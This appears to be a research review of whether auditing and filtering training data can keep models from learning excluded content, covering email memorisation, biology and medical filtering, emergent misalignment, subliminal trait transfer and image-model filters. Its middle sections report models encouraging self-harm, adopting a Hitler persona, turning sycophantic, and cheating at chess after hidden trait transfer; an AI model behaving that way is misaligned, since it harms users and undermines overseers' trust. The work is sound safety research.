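A model can still output a predictable passage after it is deleted from the training data, because the remaining data determine how the passage continues. They don't determine a random ten-digit phone number, so a model that has learned only the format would write a particular number about once in ten billion attempts, which gives a query count Q of about 30 billion.

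Email addresses are easier to guess. Suppose a company with 10,000 employees forms its addresses from first names and surnames, and the names are drawn from 1,000 equally common first names and 10,000 equally common surnames. There are ten million possible addresses, so a model that has learned the pattern would need about 30 million attempts to be reasonably sure of producing a particular person's. But one guess in a thousand would be some employee's address, so Q for the whole category "addresses of employees" is only about 3,000. Deleting an arbitrary string therefore protects that string quite well, but it doesn't protect its category as well.

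Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, studied how the rest of the training data affects whether a model reveals an email address. They inserted real addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of an energy company's emails, into encyclopedia passages and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on them. Each address occurred exactly once. At regular intervals, they prompted the model with 25,000 short excerpts from web pages and searched its outputs for the addresses.

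Borkar and colleagues found 177 addresses that the model didn't output soon after training on them but did output later, after training on other text. For each address, they went back to the last model saved before the address appeared in the outputs, removed text containing the names in the address from the next stretch of training, and repeated that stretch. After this, the model still produced only 10 of the 177 addresses.

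The earlier training data always contained the addresses, so this experiment doesn't test whether a model can produce an address it has never seen. It shows that later training text with similar names can lead the model to output an address it had partly learned. Other text can sometimes have the same effect. When the researchers replaced the later text with different text for four of the addresses, the model still produced them in about 36% of trials. An auditor who checks each file separately would see nothing wrong with a page that mentions another person called John, even though that page may help the model reveal the first John's address.

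In another experiment, closer to what a developer might do after a complaint, Borkar and colleagues deleted the addresses that the model had produced and repeated the fine-tuning from the beginning. The new model produced addresses that the earlier one had not. After four rounds of deletion and retraining, the same prompts no longer yielded any. The results show that an audit based on a model's past outputs will probably miss addresses that the next model produces. The researchers counted an address only if it was still in the training data, so it's unknown whether any deleted address came back.

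### Removing knowledge of dangerous biology

Knowledge is harder to delete than a string because different documents can convey the same fact. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to remove dual-use biology, which is research that could help both medicine and the makers of biological weapons. They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of harmless questions on subjects close to the dangerous ones.

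The filter flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model extracted from scientific papers. The strong version deletes every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase that used higher-quality text. The weak version does the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it uses a classifier to decide which flagged documents to delete, and keeps almost half of them. Each version added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

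Every question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25%. On the original test, a program that always picks the longest answer scores 46%, so O’Brien and colleagues discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format that presents each option separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. The last column of the table is an average over four tests of general knowledge and language.

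| Filter | Biology, options visible | Biology, options not visible | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering lowered the models' scores to about the level of guessing when they couldn't see the answer options, but when they could, the filtered models still scored nine or ten points above that level. The test has 868 questions, so sampling error accounts for only about three points. The models may have used permitted biology to rule out implausible options, or learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect in a related experiment. They may also have learned some answers from documents the filter missed.

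The filter's detection rate is hard to judge. The list of terms found 98% of the relevant documents in the team's test sets, which were made up of scientific papers, rewrites of those papers as lectures, exams or articles, and web pages that the list had already flagged. The test sets therefore can't be used to estimate how many relevant web pages contain fewer than two of the terms.

Even a 98% detection rate leaves a lot of relevant text in the data. For another of the team's models, the classifier made the final decision at a much less cautious setting and removed 0.94% of the roughly 410 million documents in the main phase, or about 3.9 million. If these were the truly relevant documents and the list misses 2% of them, about 79,000 stayed in the data of the models in the table. Those models still scored close to chance when they couldn't see the options, so an imperfect audit was apparently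 good enough here. In contrast, the pictures of children that Creţu and colleagues' filter missed may have been enough for an image model to learn from.

The unfiltered model also had little knowledge of the subject. The team stopped increasing that model's training once it scored 50% on the public version of the test, and used the rest of the budget on the filtered models. A much more capable model might infer more of the answers from the biology that the filter leaves in.

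### Training the filtered models further

Filtering also made the biology models hard to retrain. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't raise their biology scores, but the cleaned image model in *No Safe Dose* became less safe after fine-tuning on safe pictures. This is probably because encyclopedia articles don't contain the specialised facts needed to answer biology questions, whereas the image model had already learned the parts it needed to produce unsafe images.

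In a University of Oxford press release (2025), Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious in the paper. Three hundred million tokens are only about 0.05% of the original training data, and they concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be obtaining good data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much such material an attacker would need.

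### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A user can also give the model the missing knowledge without changing its parameters. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models did badly when they saw only the question but well when the prompt also contained the abstract, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them.

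Bogen and colleagues had described this weakness for prompts in general, and it matters more when a model can search the web. The audit then protects only against questions whose answers are hard to find. For information that is easy to find, the developer needs some form of suppression. O'Brien and colleagues tried Circuit Breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a chosen topic. With this added, the filtered models could no longer use the abstracts. But none of the defences, alone or together, withstood fine-tuning combined with text in the prompt.

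Filtering also seems to work less well against harmful behaviour than against factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, whose training data had been filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while a model needs no particular facts to be insulting or to comply with a harmful request. It may also infer such behaviour from examples that are each harmless. In the image models, filtering similarly reduced nudity but not hate.

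### Filtering single tokens

A model may learn a subject from very short passages inside documents on something else. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, some of which contained a sentence or two of French, and the model learned some basic French from those sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use this case to argue against filtering whole documents. An auditor who sorts whole documents must either keep such sentences or throw away the English around them.

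Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. A classifier uses the text on both sides of each token to estimate whether it is medical, since "virus" may also appear in an article on computer security. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

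The pair trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated a "compute slowdown" for each, which is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with placeholders.

A 7,000-fold slowdown can also be expressed as a reduction in model size. If developers increase parameters and data in proportion, computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters would predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 21 million. No model in the series is that small, so the 7,000-fold figure probably depends on extrapolating the measured trend. For document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered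 model has about 330 million parameters, well inside the measured range.

The filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering made correct answers to everyday health questions at least ten times rarer. But the models still wrote about medicine. One response described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another listed cancer among the possible causes of dry lips. The filtering therefore succeeds if a developer wants to exclude usable medical knowledge, but fails if the excluded category is any text that gives medical advice, because the models still give advice, though of lower quality.

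The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random and trained new models, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting everything that looks slightly suspicious. This removes nearly all the medical text but also much harmless text, and it made the models somewhat worse at other subjects.

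Token filtering also made medical knowledge harder to restore through later training. For the largest models, restoring it took about 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, a method meant to make a trained model forget a subject. However, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to their original training, than smaller ones did.

The slowdown increased with model size throughout the series, which is encouraging for developers of larger models. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few more in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' biology models were about four times as large as the largest medical model, and leading commercial models are far larger than either.

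Commercial developers have published little that could settle whether dataset audits can guarantee that a model never outputs an excluded category. According to Rathi and Radford, most leading laboratories do some filtering for safety. They cite a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which Chen and colleagues reduced a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by filtering documents. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what several companies had said about filtering the data of their released models. None of the companies explained precisely what they had removed, how much, how they had found it or how they had tested the result.

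### Genome models without certain viruses

Genome models learn from DNA much as language models learn from text, by predicting the next letter of a sequence. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe a model with up to 40 billion parameters that learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other related organisms) but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

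Evo 2 predicted the genomes of the excluded viruses poorly. Brixi and colleagues also tested how well it predicted the effects of mutations on proteins. It did about as well as leading protein models on proteins from bacteria and humans, but its estimates for proteins from viruses that infect humans had no correlation with laboratory measurements. Training on the permitted genomes, including those of bacterial viruses, does not seem to have made up for the missing ones.

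This result supports the developer's side more clearly than most of the image experiments do. The audit was probably easier too, because genome databases usually record which organism a sequence comes from, while web pages aren't labelled as containing dangerous biology. But both tests measure how well the model predicts existing sequences, which is only indirect evidence about what it could generate. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on the governance of such models, adds that if data shape capabilities this strongly, outsiders can't easily judge a model whose training data are secret. The exclusion can also be partly undone once the parameters are public, since *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* reports that further training on the excluded kind of data restored some of the missing predictive ability.

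## Behaviour that no single training example shows

The audits described so far test each file separately and clear the dataset if every file passes. This makes sense for a category that a file either shows or doesn't show, such as pictures of children. But a model can learn a fact or a habit from thousands of files together, even when no single file contains it. A reviewer who made no mistakes would pass every one of those files, and the model could still learn what the audit was meant to exclude.

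Most experiments on this problem fine-tune models already trained on a large part of the web, so they test whether a clean fine-tuning dataset is enough. Only a few test what happens when a category is absent from all of the model's training data.

### A fact from scattered hints

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could reconstruct censored knowledge from hints in other documents. They gave Paris and four other large cities meaningless names such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, only on distances and directions between these cities and known places. One document might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, which puts the city somewhere on a circle thousands of kilometres across. A second distance narrows this to at most two points, and a third is usually enough to tell which is correct.

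The researchers left out known places within 2,000 km of each hidden city and added noise to the distances. They trained ten models on about 5,000 documents per city. When asked which city a number stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time. They also assigned a 57% probability to the correct local food when the wrong answers came from neighbouring countries.

The models probably inferred the cities' identities during training rather than while answering. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities when the team put up to 200 of the documents in its prompt and didn't let it reason in writing.

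In another task, each training example was a single coin flip, and the models had to learn whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Distinguishing these with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no single example is enough to determine the answer. For 22 of 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models and all eight fine-tuned GPT-4 models, the probabilities they assigned to the two answers identified the right coin.

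The models did worse on harder structures. When the data mixed two arithmetic functions without naming them, the models beat the baseline but still did poorly. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could piece together anything dangerous this way. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and today's models are far stronger than either. The results in *Deep Ignorance* are somewhat reassuring, because its filtered models scored close to chance when the answer options were hidden, despite all the permitted biology in their data.

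The hints may also be spread across different datasets. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training data to make inferences about later examples. Separate audits of each dataset could miss such a combination.

### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow flaw

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o only on computer code with security holes. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then responded to questions unrelated to programming by encouraging users to hurt themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and advocating human eradication. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026. An auditor searching for security holes would have rejected the code, but one searching for encouragement of self-harm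 would have found none, because the examples were bad in a different category from the outputs.

Domingues and colleagues tested how widely the effect occurs by fine-tuning eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. They used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, and left out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. They measured the change in each kind of misbehaviour as

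Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. If a model deceives in 50% of its answers before and 70% after, Δ is 0.4.

The average Δ was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B, 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and close to zero for the controls. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on ability tests, so part of its Δ may reflect a general loss of ability. Qwen3.8's low Δ may have a technical cause. The team used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the model's own parameters, and in Qwen3.8 these matrices left many components untouched.

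The insecure code itself had a much weaker effect on these models than on GPT-4o. On eight questions from the original study, the models' average rate of misaligned answers was 0.00. But the larger test still found changes that a developer who repeated only the original test would have missed, including a Δ of 0.18 for discrimination.

Mixing in good data reduces the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once that share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, and five of six models showed negligible misalignment. The sixth, trained on risky financial advice, gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.

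In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public website, using the most upvoted answers in one dataset and the most downvoted in another. Both datasets made the models more misaligned on unrelated questions, but the downvoted answers had a larger effect. This case would be harder for an auditor, who would have little reason to reject popular chemistry answers. The result is hard to reconcile with the near-zero controls in Domingues and colleagues' study. One possible explanation is that harmless fine-tuning can undo some of a model's earlier safety training, as several older studies found.

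### Harmless facts about one person

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, produced misalignment by fine-tuning on facts that are individually innocuous but together imply a persona. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, obtained a similar effect without fine-tuning. They put harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. After about ten facts, the model identified as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions had fallen from about 92 to about 53. With 32 facts, alignment was between 20% and 30%. GPT-4.1 adopted the identity up to about 90% of the time, but its alignment fell only to between 70% and 80%.

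The harmless facts selected a harmful persona that the model had already learned from its pretraining data. If nothing in the model's training had mentioned Hitler or anyone like him, those facts could not have identified him, and there would have been no such persona to select.

Much of emergent misalignment may have the same explanation. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a pretrained model can simulate many personas, and alignment training makes a helpful assistant the default. Narrow fine-tuning on bad examples could then shift the model towards a different persona. Zhang and colleagues found some support for the role of earlier training. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in its alignment scores afterwards.

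If this explanation is right, these experiments are evidence against auditing only the last dataset, but not against auditing all the training data. A full audit would be much more work, since it would have to remove villains, crimes and dictators from the pretraining data. None of these experiments trained a model from scratch on data without them.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, the data contain nothing that a reader could connect with what the model learns. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment.

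1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers.
2. They delete every response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

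Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that they also passed traits through code and written reasoning. In that paper's own experiments, each student taught the next, and a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly. Traits can also pass through ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students trained on filtered paraphrases written by GPT-4.1 nano picked up two of five traits strongly, two weakly and one not at all. A developer who tests only for the teacher's traits may miss others, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits too.

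Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In one test, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1.

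But a student's failure to learn a trait doesn't show that the data are free of it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) detected the teacher's favourite animal in datasets that had barely changed a Llama student. When they trained only the student's token embeddings, Llama students learned the preference too. This method doesn't use LoRA, so LoRA can't fully explain the effect.

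The usual experiment works when teacher and student start from the same parameters. Some algebra shows why this helps. Let Δ now be the small change that training made to the teacher's parameters. On a given input, the change shifts the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where the matrix J contains the rates at which the outputs respond to each parameter. A student at the same starting point, taking a small step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

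Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

To a first approximation, the student therefore never moves away from the teacher's parameters, whatever the inputs are about. This doesn't show how much of a particular trait the student acquires. There is no such reason to expect a student with different starting parameters to move towards the teacher.

A shared start is not always necessary. Hu and colleagues used an existing method to select 25,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset of 740,000, choosing pairs that agreed with a hidden instruction to be sycophantic or malicious. Training on these pairs made five models more sycophantic or more misaligned, including four unrelated to the model used to select the pairs. Earlier research had found that pairs selected this way appear unrelated to the instruction. But a pretrained model probably already knows about sycophancy and malice.

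### Skills the student had never seen

Two experiments rule out that possibility. In one, from the original study by Cloud and colleagues, a small "teacher" network learns to recognise handwritten digits, but also has a few extra outputs that mean nothing. A student with the same starting parameters then trains on images of random noise, copying only the teacher's extra outputs. As *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains, the student never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs. Cloud and colleagues found that it still recognised more than half of the digits, whereas guessing would get a tenth right. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) presents evidence from a similar experiment that the student's training steps remain partly aligned with those that would improve its digit recognition.

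The digit network only classifies pictures. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) come closest to showing a generative model producing something absent from all its training data. They built a tiny neural network with 420 random parameters that turns four whole numbers into four others. Because its parameters are random, the pretraining text can't have contained this function.

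The teacher, a Qwen3.6 model, learned the function from 50,000 examples until its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the results. It then continued 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 unrelated instructions. The researchers filtered out all digits and words related to the task, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. This student's predictions explained 38% of the variation, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula fitted directly to the examples. Before training, only three of the model's 3,000 answers were in the right format.

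This result required training the student on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. When trained on the written text alone, the student learned the answer format, but its answers explained none of the variation. Transfer was weaker for two other random functions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a new skill can pass through an ordinary text dataset, although developers who train one model to imitate another sometimes use such probabilities.

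Training on text alone did strengthen an existing skill. A student model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a letter-counting teacher model's answers to unrelated instructions. Nemotron, a model from a different family, did not meaningfully improve after training on a similar dataset, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for a control.

Dubiński and colleagues also steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game and had it write number sequences. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities for these numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. Control students, whose teachers had not been steered to cheat, tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

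In all the subliminal learning experiments that use a teacher's outputs, researchers first gave the teacher the trait. If no model that contributed to the data had learned an excluded category, there would be nothing to pass on. A developer who trains on a model's outputs therefore needs to know what that model was trained on, because the outputs may look clean.

### Auditing the dataset as a whole

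Some newer audits try to work out what a dataset would teach if a model learned from all of it. Hu and colleagues do this by searching for the hidden instruction behind a dataset. If a teacher wrote the data under an instruction s\*, the average loss of the original model under another instruction s is

L(s) = constant + KL(s\* ‖ s),

where KL measures how far the model's outputs under s differ from its outputs under s\*. KL is zero when s equals s\* and, under mild conditions, positive for every other instruction. The instruction that best predicts the data should therefore be the teacher's.

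Checking every possible instruction is impossible. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, first adjusts a block of numbers that replaces an instruction until the model predicts the data well. It then has the model put those numbers into words and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. SALVE identified the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences. An earlier method that SALVE builds on did so in 7 of 20 runs, and seven other methods never did. Cloud and colleagues had already shown that language models can't identify the animal by reading the sequences.

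SALVE still named the animal when the researchers mixed unrelated numbers into the data, as long as the mixture still changed the student's behaviour. On the selected answer pairs, it recovered a revealing instruction in at least one of three runs for almost every model, but it almost never did so on randomly chosen pairs. It was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from direct changes to its internal activity rather than from a written instruction.

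In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict emergent misalignment before training. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Ten of the datasets consisted of flawed examples that had each passed a safety monitor, so an item-by-item audit with that monitor would have cleared every example.

In their forecasting system, a language model reads 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a report on harmful patterns. Another step rates how consistently and how broadly the data encourage misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how common the failure is in general and how prone the model is to it before training on the dataset. In tests on unseen models and datasets, the system ranked a case that went wrong above one that didn't about 80% of the time. Guessing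 would score 50%, and 17 leading language models forecasting directly from 100 examples scored between 48% and 65%.

This is useful for screening but far from a guarantee. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad cases, the system was right 69.7% of the time. About 22% of the original cases went wrong. If the system makes both kinds of error equally often, the share of cleared cases that would still go wrong is

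0.22 × 0.303 / (0.22 × 0.303 + 0.78 × 0.697) ≈ 11%.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. Models trained on the remaining data usually did better on multiple-choice tests of misalignment, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

A developer can learn more by fine-tuning a trial model first. In the OpenAI paper, an internal feature linked to a misaligned persona was already active when 5% of the data was bad, though the model did not yet misbehave in tests. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found that the rate of a behaviour on the fine-tuning subject largely predicts its rate on other subjects. The relationship was roughly the same for Qwen and Llama models. Training only the later layers weakened the spread of unsafe behaviour to other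 subjects.

These methods have been applied only to small fine-tuning datasets, with 1,000 examples in Chen and colleagues' study and up to 25,000 pairs in Hu and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues list pretraining among the cases that still need testing. Their system also forecasts only failures that someone has named in advance.

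## Released models trained on filtered or licensed data

Researchers built or fine-tuned most of the models described so far, each to answer a single research question, and many are small. Commercial image models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of pictures, and their users try many more prompts than a research team could. If a developer filters such a model's data and users still obtain the excluded category, the filter wasn't enough to prevent that output at full scale.

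It is harder to find out why the filter failed. Developers often keep their training data secret and may change the data, text encoder and network all at once between versions. A closed service may also refuse prompts or block finished pictures. Creţu and colleagues think developers of closed models probably combine data filtering with other safeguards, so an outsider who gets no forbidden picture can't tell which safeguard prevented it.

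### The filter in Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI filtered sexual content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight model released in November 2022. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that founder Emad Mostaque gave child safety as the reason. He wrote that an open model can't have both children and sexual content: "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW" (not safe for work). Creţu and colleagues later tested removing children from training data instead.

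According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company trained the model from scratch on a subset of LAION-5B filtered to remove explicit pornography. LAION's classifier scores each picture on how likely it is to be unsafe, and Stability AI set the threshold at 0.1. Microsoft describes this threshold as conservative in its catalogue entry for version 2.1.

Such a low threshold also removes many harmless pictures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and that users had to work harder to generate people. The company then fine-tuned version 2.0 on data from a less aggressive filter to address this, and released the result as version 2.1 on 7 December. Microsoft's entry still gives 0.1 as the threshold for 2.1, so it probably doesn't describe this fine-tuning.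 Most later studies used 2.1, so they are a poor test of the original, stricter filter.

Stability AI also replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP, which LAION had developed. Users soon noticed that prompts naming the game artist Greg Rutkowski no longer produced his style, and some suspected that the company had deleted his work. Mostaque denied this and blamed the new encoder, saying that OpenAI's data had contained many celebrities and artists while LAION's did not. Fortune (2022) also attributes the loss of artists' styles to the encoder, and attributes the drop in sexual content to the cleaned data.

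If Mostaque is right, the model had trained on Rutkowski's pictures, but users couldn't get his style by typing his name. A model's failure to produce something is therefore weak evidence that its training data lack it. The new encoder may also have made sexual prompts less effective, so the filter may account for only part of the drop in sexual content.

### What later tests found

*Selective Amnesia* (2023) compared version 2.1 with version 1.4, which had no such filter. One test used 4,703 prompts from I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and another used 1,000 pictures generated from a direct request for nudity. The NudeNet detector counted exposed body parts and could count several in the same picture.

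| Exposed body part | 1.4, I2P prompts | 2.1, I2P prompts | 1.4, direct request | 2.1, direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female breasts | 295 | 154 | 1,389 | 685 |
| Female genitalia | 23 | 14 | 453 | 201 |
| Male breasts | 21 | 12 | 8 | 110 |
| Male genitalia | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Buttocks | 40 | 24 | 110 | 149 |

Detections of female breasts fell by about half in both tests. If every detection of female genitalia was correct and came from a different picture, the query count Q for the direct request rose from 5 to 14. The increase in bare male chests may mean 2.1 generated more men, but the detector often confuses male and female breasts.

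NudeNet also produces false alarms. *Selective Amnesia* edited a model to forget nudity and found that only 10 of 16 detections of female genitalia in its pictures were correct. *Scissorhands* (2024), which used a different editing method, found that 7 of 9 pictures flagged for exposed breasts were false alarms. These edited models rarely drew nudity, so false alarms probably make up a smaller share of the detections for 2.1. False alarms could still make the filter look less effective than it was. For example, if 50 of the breast detections for each version on the I2P prompts were wrong, the true count fell from 245 to 104, a drop of 58% rather than the measured 48%.

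*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) also tested version 2.0, which was trained with a stricter filter, and found that it could still generate nudity. A manual check found 60% fewer instances of male genitalia than with 1.4. The paper's method, which edits the finished 1.4 model, reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Editing is a form of suppression that fine-tuning can undo. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) retested version 2.1 and again found nudity.

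Not every such picture is a failure of the filter. Stability AI said it had filtered out explicit pornography, whereas NudeNet counts any exposed body part, including armpits, bellies and feet. These three made up more than half of all detections in the I2P test of version 1.4. The tests may also count a painted nude as a failure, even though the company never promised to exclude it.

In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and the later XL to generate ten pictures for each of 1,334 prompts, most of them sexual. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker flagged 20.9% of the pictures from 1.5, 14.4% from 2.1 and 11.3% from XL. For prompts drawn at random from this set, Q is therefore 13, 20 and 25, respectively.

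Version 2.1 drew fewer sexual pictures than 1.5 when prompted with explicit sexual words, but it still drew nude women when the prompt named certain artists. In one case the prompt asked for clothes, and the model drew a figure who wore some but was still exposed. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate these artists with nudity rather than with their styles. A filter aimed at pornography may well have kept paintings of nudes, which would be enough for the model to learn this association.

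Two of the researchers also looked at violent, disturbing, hateful and political pictures and saw no clear improvement across the three versions. One likely reason is that LAION had labelled only pornographic or sexualised content, so developers had no comparable label for the other categories.

Wu and colleagues can't explain why XL did better, because Stability AI has not disclosed its training data. They suggest that the company filtered more thoroughly and added pictures by various artists. When they examined 21 sexually explicit prompts by hand, 19 produced harmless pictures that only partly matched the request. The model may have lacked the necessary training pictures, or the company may have suppressed what the model had learned.

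Users could also add the excluded content back. Mostaque told critics of the filter that they could fine-tune the model on sexual pictures, and said removing learned content was much harder than adding it. A community project called Unstable Diffusion was already planning to raise money for unrestricted models.

### OpenAI's filters and their side effects

In 2022 OpenAI reported that it had removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data for DALL·E 2, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. The filter was one of several guardrails OpenAI described, so customers couldn't test its effect separately.

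The filter removed more pictures of women than of men. It reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the data by 14% and of "man" by 6%, according to The Decoder. Biased classifiers may have contributed to the difference. OpenAI corrected most of it by reweighting, which makes some of the remaining examples count more during training. After reweighting, the changes were about 1% for "woman" and −1% for "man".

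Reweighting restores the balance between women and men, but it can't bring back a kind of picture that the filter has deleted. In Creţu and colleagues' experiment, for example, the mothers looked older after filtering. Reweighting may also increase the influence of any sexual pictures of women that the filter missed. OpenAI found that DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced its training pictures, so a missed picture could reappear nearly unchanged.

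According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI later relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones, such as those for graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against pictures of women. Stability AI had relaxed its filter for a similar reason, to get people back into the data. In both cases, a strict filter had damaged a popular use of the product, so the developer let more borderline pictures through.

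Other biases may have causes unrelated to filtering. Wu and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion models for photographs of people in ten occupations. Version 1.5 produced images of only one gender for two of the occupations, version 2.1 for seven, and XL for eight. Nobody has tested whether the filters contributed to this.

### Seventeen models over three years

Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight image models released between October 2022 and early 2026 with their prompts, 90% of which were adversarial. The share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year, or roughly 20 points in total. Images of hate and self-harm increased most steeply, while nudity stayed flat. The rank correlation between release date and unsafe rate was 0.58, where 1 would mean every newer model was less safe than every older one. If the models were independent, a correlation this strong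 would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time. Models from the same developer often share data and methods, so the evidence may be somewhat weaker than this suggests.

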